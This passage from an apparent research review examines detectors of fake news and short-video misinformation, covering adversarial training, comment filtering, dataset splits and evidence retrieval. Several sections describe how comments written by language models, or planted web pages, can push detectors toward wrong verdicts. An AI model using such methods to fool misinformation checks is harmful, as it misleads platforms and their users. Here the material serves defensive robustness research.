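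Tong and colleagues trained CogniDir and GenFEND twice more. Over the three runs, CogniDir averaged 0.943 on Weibo16 after retraining and GenFEND averaged 0.862, and both varied little. CogniDir was ahead in all nine comparisons, and seven of the differences were statistically significant. Only two, both from before the retraining, would remain significant after a standard correction for making nine comparisons. However, three runs are too few for a sensitive test, and some of the gaps are large. The repeated runs measure how much the result depends on chance in training, but not how much it would change with different articles.

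The scores also don't show how well the retrained detector does on unaltered comments, which a platform would need to know. The column for original comments appears to describe the detector before retraining. Song and colleagues did measure how retraining affects performance on unaltered comments and found a reassuringly small drop, but they tested a different detector.

### Learning to resist or learning to recognise

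The same three language models wrote the misleading comments for training and for testing, and each comment was meant to push the detector towards the wrong label. A detector could therefore do well by recognising how these models write and choosing the opposite of the label the comment suggests. For example, if a comment in that style casts doubt on an article, the article is real.

In one of the paper's own checks, a single model, Qwen-32B, wrote all the misleading comments. Although these comments were meant to mislead the retrained detector, it scored 0.924 on RumourEval-19 with them, compared with 0.822 on the original comments. This suggests that the detector had learned features of Qwen's writing, as Tong and colleagues suspect. They mixed three models in the main experiment to prevent this, and the score fell to 0.812. Mixing makes the shortcut harder to learn, but a detector can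 still learn three styles instead of one.

Such a shortcut would be harmful in practice. Suppose opponents of the man with the water video use a language model to write misleading comments against him. These comments push towards the correct verdict, but a detector that has learned to reverse them would fail to flag his video. It could also reverse a sincere viewer's criticism if the viewer had used a language model to tidy it up.

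Tong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully test comments from unfamiliar models or prompts, and that artificial comments can't fully represent the misleading comments people post. They compared a few of their artificial comments with real ones, such as the claim that actors had staged the Boston Marathon bombing, but this shows only that the real comments use similar kinds of argument.

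They could use their existing data for a harder test by training the detector on comments from two of the language models and testing it on the third, or by leaving one kind of comment out of training. The real comments that Koren and colleagues took from other articles would be an even harder test, because they have no artificial style for the detector to recognise.

### Filtering or weighting comments instead

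Chang and colleagues criticise adversarial training because it requires retraining the whole detector and may protect only against the examples used in training. They leave the detector unchanged and filter the replies before it receives them. A small neural network learns to compress ordinary replies and reconstruct them. It should reconstruct unusual replies badly, so the filter keeps only the replies with the smallest reconstruction errors. The filter then groups these into at most three clusters and passes on the most typical reply from each.

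They tested the filter on posts with misleading replies of the kind that Song and colleagues had used. The detector had to choose between three labels for RumorEval2019, another name for RumourEval-19, and four for the Twitter datasets, which makes the task harder than sorting rumours from non-rumours. The table gives its accuracy:

| Dataset | Original replies | Misleading replies, no filter | Filter keeps 25% | Filter keeps 5% |
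|---|---|---|---|---|
| RumorEval2019 | 64.6% | 33.4% | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| Twitter15 | 85.6% | 34.0% | 75.0% | 80.1% |
| Twitter16 | 84.5% | 28.1% | 71.8% | 77.0% |

The filter restored most of the lost accuracy, and it worked better the fewer replies it kept. When it keeps 5% of replies, a conversation with 30 is left with two. Choosing two at random would also remove a single misleading reply from most conversations, so the results don't show how much of the improvement comes from recognising unusual replies. With so few replies, the detector also has to rely mainly on the post itself.

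Unusualness is not a reliable sign that a comment is misleading. In the COVID-19 study by Medina Serrano and colleagues, the useful comments were the conspiratorial minority, and a filter that prefers typical comments might remove many of them. It might also let through real comments from other articles and newer artificial ones. Koren and colleagues report that software can identify the older artificial comments with 99% accuracy, but the misleading comments in the study by Tong and colleagues were much closer to ordinary ones. On a measure of how far a comment's meaning lies from the average, they scored only 0.25 to 0.35 standard deviations higher than ordinary comments.

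A less drastic method keeps every comment but lets the detector learn how much weight to give each one. Song and colleagues' detector learns such weights for the links between replies. One misleading reply lowered its accuracy on Twitter15 to 71.1% with these weights and to 62.2% without them. On Pheme, the weights made almost no difference.

*RumorGuard* (Xia and Jia, 2026) learns an importance score for each reply and uses it to reduce the influence of irrelevant replies. It reports better results than earlier detectors on five public datasets. The abstract mentions no test with deliberately misleading replies, which might get high scores because they can be highly relevant to a post.

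## Short-video detectors that rely less on real comments

Adversarial training and filtering are meant to limit the damage from altered comments. Detectors can also rely less on comments. Research on this approach has concentrated on short news videos from TikTok and similar platforms. These videos often have no comments.

### FakeSV and SV-FEND

Qi, Bu and colleagues (2022) introduced *FakeSV*, the dataset that most later studies use. They took 854 event descriptions from fact-checkers' articles and searched for matching videos on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and its rival Kuaishou. They labelled a video fake if its title and content together reported something verifiably false. After balancing the classes, they had 1,827 fake, 1,827 real and 1,884 debunking videos about 738 events. Later studies train and test only on the fake and real videos, so their scores don't show how often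 a detector mistakes a debunking video for a fake.

Only 68% of the fake videos and 75% of the real ones had comments. Comments expressing doubt, such as "Really?", appeared on 18% of the fake videos and 4% of the real ones. Flagging every video with a doubting comment would give 82% precision on this balanced set but miss 82% of the fakes. If 5% of videos were fake, precision would be 19%.

Qi and colleagues built a detector, SV-FEND, that combines comments with other inputs. It has a separate encoder, a pre-trained neural network, for each kind of input:

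- Text. BERT encodes the title and the words in the video.
- Sound. VGGish, a network for audio, encodes speech, background noise and music together.
- Pictures. One network encodes still frames, and another encodes movement across 16 frames at a time.
- Comments. BERT encodes each comment separately. The dataset has up to 100 per video.
- Uploader. BERT encodes the account's description of itself and any verified description.

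SV-FEND averages the comments, giving more weight to those with more likes. If a video has k comments with L likes in total, a comment with l likes has the weight (l + 1)/(L + k). Suppose 100 comments have 900 likes in total. A new comment without likes gets 0.1% of the weight, while one with 500 likes gets 33%. The formula limits the effect of many unpopular comments, but one popular comment, or one with fake likes, can dominate the average.

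The detector combines its inputs using attention. For each word, an attention layer scores how relevant each moment of the soundtrack is, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average the sound vectors. If three moments score 2, 1 and 0, their weights are proportional to e², e¹ and e⁰, which gives 67%, 24% and 9%. A second layer does the same with text and frames. A final layer combines the results with the movement, comments and uploader profile.

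### What sound and comments add

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Bullets Fly*, tested several inputs separately. On FakeSV, a classifier based on the audio encoder wav2vec2 was 75.5% accurate with sound alone, compared with 74.0% for still images and 81.4% for text. The audio result is far above the 58.5% that Hou and colleagues' hand-built features reached on the prostate cancer videos, but the videos differ, and a neural encoder can pick up words and background music as well as the voice.

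The text-only classifier also scored slightly higher than SV-FEND with all its inputs, which the same comparison lists at 80.9%. The benefit of adding inputs besides text evidently depends on how well a detector combines them.

Li, Chiam and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Learning for Fake News Detection in Short Videos*, measured what sound adds to pictures and text. They used FakeTT, a dataset of 1,991 English-language TikTok videos from 2024, and VESV, their own set of 603 TikTok videos. Besides SV-FEND, they tested FakingRecipe, which looks for signs of how people select and edit material for fake videos, and their own detector, HFN. HFN uses an encoder that its developers trained to match sounds with written descriptions. The table gives the macro F1:

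| Detector | FakeTT, no sound | FakeTT, with sound | VESV, no sound | VESV, with sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SV-FEND | 0.757 | 0.756 | 0.720 | 0.750 |
| FakingRecipe | 0.721 | 0.777 | 0.703 | 0.771 |
| HFN | 0.778 | 0.799 | 0.779 | 0.803 |

Sound helped in five of the six comparisons, but two of the scores with sound may come from different test videos than the scores without it. Li, Chiam and colleagues took FakingRecipe's FakeTT score with sound from the original paper, and their score for SV-FEND with sound is identical to one published elsewhere. Their figures for HFN are more reliable, and they show that sound added a little over two percentage points on both datasets. On VESV, that gain is only two or three videos per run, because each test had 102 videos.

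Most newer detectors don't use real comments, so the newer studies provide little evidence about their value. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* that FakeTT has no comments or uploader profiles, so SV-FEND has to run without them on that dataset.

The closest thing to a test of how much comments help is a reimplementation of Medina Serrano and colleagues' classifier, which relies on titles and comments. *Exposing Cross-Modal Consistency for Fake News Detection in Short-Form Videos* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists its accuracy as 76.4% on FakeSV and 62.5% on FakeTT. FakeTT's lack of comments may explain part of the drop, but the datasets also differ in language, platform and mix of videos. Even with comments, the method was much less accurate on FakeSV's general news than on COVID-19 conspiracy videos,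 where it had reached 89.4%.

### Splitting by event or by date

Douyin and Kuaishou have no equivalent of a retweet, so people edit a video and upload it again. Qi and colleagues found more near-copies among fake videos than among real ones. If researchers divide the videos at random, one copy can end up in the training set and another in the test set. The detector can then label the test copy correctly by recognising the footage, without learning anything that helps with a new event.

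ICTMCG's *FakeSV*, the dataset's code repository, provides two stricter splits. The event-based split keeps all videos about an event in either the training set or the test set. The temporal split trains on older videos and tests on newer ones, which is closer to how a platform would use a detector. However, the event-based split can still train on videos from after the test event, and the temporal split can leave the same rumour in both sets, because some rumours return. Of 434 events with debunking videos, 39% had new fake videos after a debunking video had appeared.

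A split by date can also change the proportion of fakes. Tian and colleagues' results for FakeTT imply a test set of 200 real and 99 fake videos, or 33% fakes, compared with about 63% among the older videos. The reimplemented comment classifier was 62.5% accurate on this test, while labelling every video real would score 66.9%.

None of the newer studies runs the same detector on both a random split and a stricter one, so the size of the advantage from random splitting is unknown. Comparisons between papers can't fill the gap, because several of them mix splits:

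- HFN's scores come from random splits, but some of the scores it is compared with come from papers that split by date.
- CEVA, a detector from 2026, uses a split by event. Its paper lists scores for two older detectors that match those from the split by date to two decimal places.
- The precision and recall that Luo, Zhang and colleagues report for their detector imply that about 59% of their FakeTT test videos were fake. Their score for SV-FEND matches the one from the split by date, where 33% were fake.

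In these papers, a lead of two or three points over an older detector is therefore weak evidence of progress. Ablations are more informative because they test every version on the same videos.

### Looking for mismatches within the video

Many fake news videos combine real footage with a false caption or voiceover. A detector can look for the mismatch and ignore the comments.

Tian and colleagues' detector, MAGIC³, encodes the text, the frames and the emotion in the sound. It calculates a consistency score from 0 to 1 for each pair of inputs and an overall score from the three. Attention layers compare single words with single frames, and another module measures how far sound and picture diverge over time. A classifier uses all these outputs to classify the video.

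MAGIC³ was 86.7% accurate on FakeSV and 85.0% on FakeTT when the data were split by date. Removing the module with the pairwise scores lowered accuracy by 1.8 and 3.0 percentage points, respectively, and removing the comparison over time lowered it by 1.0 and 6.3 points. The FakeTT figures are somewhat uncertain because the published recall for the two classes implies an accuracy of 83.3%, not 85.0%.

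In FakeSV, text and sound scored 0.88 on average for fake videos and 0.50 for real ones, while text and picture scored only 0.16 for fakes and much higher for real videos. Tian and colleagues say this is because people make fake videos by taking existing footage and adding subtitles and a voiceover that suit each other but not the pictures.

The formula for the pairwise scores raises doubts about this explanation. For text and picture, it is

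c = σ(w · text + v · picture + b)

where text and picture are lists of numbers, w and v are lists of learned weights, b is a constant and σ is the same function that logistic regression uses. The text adds the same amount to the sum whatever the picture shows. Suppose there are two captions, about a flood and a fire, and footage of each. The sums for the two matching pairs add up to exactly the same total as the sums for the two mismatched pairs, since both totals contain each caption and each picture once. No weights can therefore give both matching pairs a high score and both mismatched pairs a low one. The score can learn which captions and which pictures are typical of fakes, but not whether they fit together. The attention layers can make real comparisons, so MAGIC³ as a whole may still detect mismatches.

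An experiment with reworded text supports the same conclusion. Tian and colleagues had a language model rewrite each video's text in neutral, formal and sensational styles while keeping the facts. Their text–picture score, which measures whether the text fits the picture on a scale from 0 to 1, should hardly change when only the tone does. But across the four versions of a fake FakeSV video, the score had a standard deviation of almost 0.3 (a variance of 0.08), compared with just under 0.2 for real videos. Leaving the rewrites out of training lowered accuracy by 2.2 points on FakeSV and 4.0 on FakeTT. The paper doesn't report how many verdicts changed when the text was reworded.

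Tian and colleagues also sent the least certain quarter of the videos to FakeSV-VLM, a larger model that another team developed for the task. This raised accuracy to 90.9% on FakeSV and 89.5% on FakeTT. They say the combination is 18 to 27 times faster than using the larger model for every video, but if a quarter of the videos still go through that model, the combination can't be more than four times faster on the same hardware.

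*CEVA* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) focuses on which frames a detector should use. The frames that best match a misleading title tend to support it, while the detail that exposes it may appear only briefly. In one example, a video's title praises police for catching a criminal, but the footage shows a drill. The frames of the arrest fit the title, but less prominent ones show barriers and people filming from close by.

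CEVA samples up to 32 frames and compares each with five texts: the title, the on-screen text, and a claim, a summary and details written by a vision-language model. It chooses six frames that match all five texts well, then six more that are at least as close to the title as the median frame but match some of the texts much better than others. With only the first six frames, CEVA gave the drill video a 39% probability of being fake. Adding the second six and descriptions of the frames raised the probability to 84%.

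CEVA was 88.0% accurate on FakeSV and 86.7% on FakeTT. Removing the model-written summary and details lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on both, more than removing any other component. The choice of frames mattered much less. In a test on FakeSV that changed only the frame selection, evenly spaced frames gave 87.4%. The published rates imply a test set of 657 videos, so CEVA's way of choosing frames got four more videos right, with 11 more fakes found and seven more false alarms. Yang and colleagues ran each version only once, and a difference of four videos could easily be due to chance.

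Both methods need some part of the video to conflict with another. CEVA missed a single-shot video of an explosion whose caption named the wrong subject, because nothing in the footage contradicted the caption. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that their detector may struggle with false videos whose parts all agree. The water video, in which a man talks to the camera under a title that matches his speech, would be such a case.

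A detector that ignores comments also depends entirely on material the uploader controls. Outsiders can no longer change the verdict, but the uploader can reword the title, record a different voiceover or cut a shot. Neither study measures how often such changes would mislead its detector.

### Simulating viewers' reactions

Generated comments are available as soon as someone uploads a video, and outsiders can't add to them or delete them. But they protect a detector only if it stops using real comments. GenFEND, a detector from 2024, used both kinds and remained vulnerable to misleading real comments in the experiment by Tong and colleagues.

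Luo, Zhang and colleagues replace real comments entirely with simulated danmaku, short comments that scroll across the screen during the moment of the video they refer to and are common on the Chinese platform Bilibili. In 100 Bilibili news videos, real danmaku were closer in meaning to the part of the video where they appeared (0.749 on a similarity scale) than to the video as a whole (0.686). This suggests that a comment's timing is useful information, though it doesn't show that simulated comments would appear at the right moments.

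Their system works in four steps:

1. It cuts the video into four-second segments, and a vision-language model describes the content and emotional tone of each.
2. A fine-tuned language model predicts how strongly viewers would react to the segment. It calculates an intensity and counts how many of four thresholds it passes. If the intensity is 2.0 and the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, it passes two, which means a "normal" reaction on a scale from "none" to "heated".
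3. A language model writes comments in different styles, with more comments for stronger reactions.
4. The detector, DM-FEND, uses these comments to decide which parts of the sound and pictures matter, and to compare text, sound and pictures segment by segment.

DM-FEND was 87.0% accurate on FakeSV and 83.4% on FakeTT. Without the generated comments, its accuracy fell to 84.3% and 81.2%.

Any facts the comments added about the event must have come from the video or the language model. The gain may come from the model's general knowledge, or from the segment descriptions it based the comments on. Giving the detector those descriptions without comments would help separate these explanations, but the main ablation doesn't include that test.

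In a published example, a generated comment under one segment describes the material as fake and includes a question about whether it is 1995 now. The comment is in effect the language model's own judgement of the segment, written as a viewer's reaction. When that judgement is wrong, the model can repeat the mistake in several comments, which the detector may treat as agreement among viewers. Real commenters sometimes know something that isn't in the video. A resident might post the laboratory results under the water video, but a model that had never been given those results could only produce a guess.

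An uploader can also manipulate simulated comments indirectly by changing the video's words or pictures, which the comments depend on.

### Searching for evidence

Luo, Li and colleagues look for outside information in web pages instead of comments. Their system, NVKE-CEI, uses GPT-4o in two roles. A content checker looks for contradictions, signs of editing and manipulative language. An evidence checker writes search queries, reads up to five results for each, and can search again before it estimates the probability that the video is fake. They separate the roles so that an initial assessment of the video doesn't influence how the model interprets the evidence.

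A small neural network, the judge, then combines the checkers' reasoning with the retrieved pages, the video's text and selected frames. The system also converts the checkers' two probabilities to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and adds their average to the judge's own result. If the content checker gives a probability of 30% and the evidence checker 90%, their log-odds are −0.85 and 2.20, which average 0.67, or a probability of 66%. If the judge's own result is −1.5 and the average has its initial weight of 1, the total is about −0.8, so the final probability is about 30% and the video passes.

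The system was 85.6% accurate on FakeSV and 86.6% on FakeTT. Luo, Li and colleagues also published how often each combination of verdicts occurred, which makes it possible to calculate how the checkers did separately:

| | FakeSV: fakes missed (of 304) | FakeSV: real videos flagged (of 238) | FakeSV: accuracy | FakeTT: fakes missed (of 99) | FakeTT: real videos flagged (of 200) | FakeTT: accuracy |
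|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content checker | 151 | 14 | 69.6% | 45 | 72 | 60.9% |
| Evidence checker | 87 | 95 | 66.4% | 14 | 101 | 61.5% |
| Whole system | 24 | 54 | 85.6% | 18 | 22 | 86.6% |

The evidence checker wrongly flagged 40% of the real videos in FakeSV and half of those in FakeTT. One likely reason, according to Luo, Li and colleagues, is that it treated a lack of evidence as proof that a video was fake. One real video was about a construction worker impaled by a steel rod. The evidence checker found no matching report, the content checker rated the accident as too improbable, and the system flagged the video. In another error, the content checker labelled a video about President Biden fake because it treated 29 February 2024 as a date that did not exist.

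Much of the accuracy comes from the judge, which was trained on labelled videos from the same dataset. On FakeTT, the two checkers agreed that 107 videos were fake, but 54 of them were real. The judge corrected 41 of these errors but wrongly labelled seven fake videos as real. Luo, Li and colleagues chose a trained judge partly because it can learn patterns specific to a dataset, such as typical wording. These patterns raise the score on that dataset but may not help on another platform.

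The evidence still helped. Removing the evidence checker lowered accuracy to 79.9% on FakeSV and 80.3% on FakeTT, a larger drop than removing the content checker caused. A newer model might also search better and be less likely to treat a claim as false just because it found no evidence for it.

Breaking news is harder, because reliable reports may not exist yet. The researchers limited the search to pages published before the fact-check, so the system couldn't copy the answer. But a fact-check may appear days after a video, and other reports may come out in between, so the test doesn't show how well the system would work in the first hour. If the town's newspaper hadn't yet covered the water rumour, the evidence checker might flag the man's video only because it found no reports, and it could flag a resident's accurate warning about a new leak for the same reason.

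Retrieved pages can also be misleading, and attackers can write them. The study cites research on poisoning attacks against fact-checking systems but doesn't test its own system with planted pages.

### Unfamiliar topics and new platforms

In *Consistent and Invariant Generalization Learning for Short-video Misinformation Detection*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how well detectors work on topics missing from their training data. They used a language model and manual checks to sort the videos in FakeSV and FakeTT by topic. They argue that detectors learn clues that change meaning between topics. For example, a logo in a political video often belongs to an official news outlet, but in health advertising both honest and false videos show product logos.

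Their own detector, DOCTOR, tries to reduce this problem in two ways. During training, it blends the representations of sound and picture in random proportions, so that neither comes to dominate. It also adds noise to the combined features and learns to remove it, which is meant to discard details specific to one topic. The table gives the accuracy on six topics that the detectors hadn't seen in training:

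| Unfamiliar topic | FakeSV: SV-FEND | FakeSV: DOCTOR | FakeTT: SV-FEND | FakeTT: DOCTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 65.1% | 77.2% | 57.3% | 70.3% |
| Society | 74.0% | 77.2% | 70.9% | 78.3% |
| Disasters | 76.4% | 81.7% | 70.2% | 74.2% |
| Health | 80.1% | 83.7% | 76.5% | 85.3% |
| Culture | 82.7% | 86.3% | 77.8% | 88.3% |
| Science | 82.8% | 88.3% | 75.2% | 78.2% |

Across the nine FakeSV topics, SV-FEND averaged 76.8%, about four points below its score on the usual test, but the drop in politics was much larger. DOCTOR did better on every topic, and removing either of its two techniques lowered its accuracy by 0.4 to 4.4 points. The paper doesn't report how many videos in each topic were fake, so a high score on a topic may partly reflect that nearly all its videos belong to one class.

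An unfamiliar platform is a harder test for a detector than unfamiliar topics. Guo and colleagues, like the studies of MAGIC³, CEVA, DM-FEND and NVKE-CEI, trained and tested on each dataset separately and never trained a detector on one dataset to test it on the other. Moving from FakeSV to FakeTT would change the language as well as the platform, but FakeSV contains videos from both Douyin and Kuaishou, so researchers could train on one platform's videos and test on the other's in the same language.

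None of these newer studies tests manipulated comments either. Such comments can't affect detectors that use no real comments. SV-FEND does use real comments, so researchers could test it by adding misleading comments to the FakeSV videos and counting how many verdicts change.
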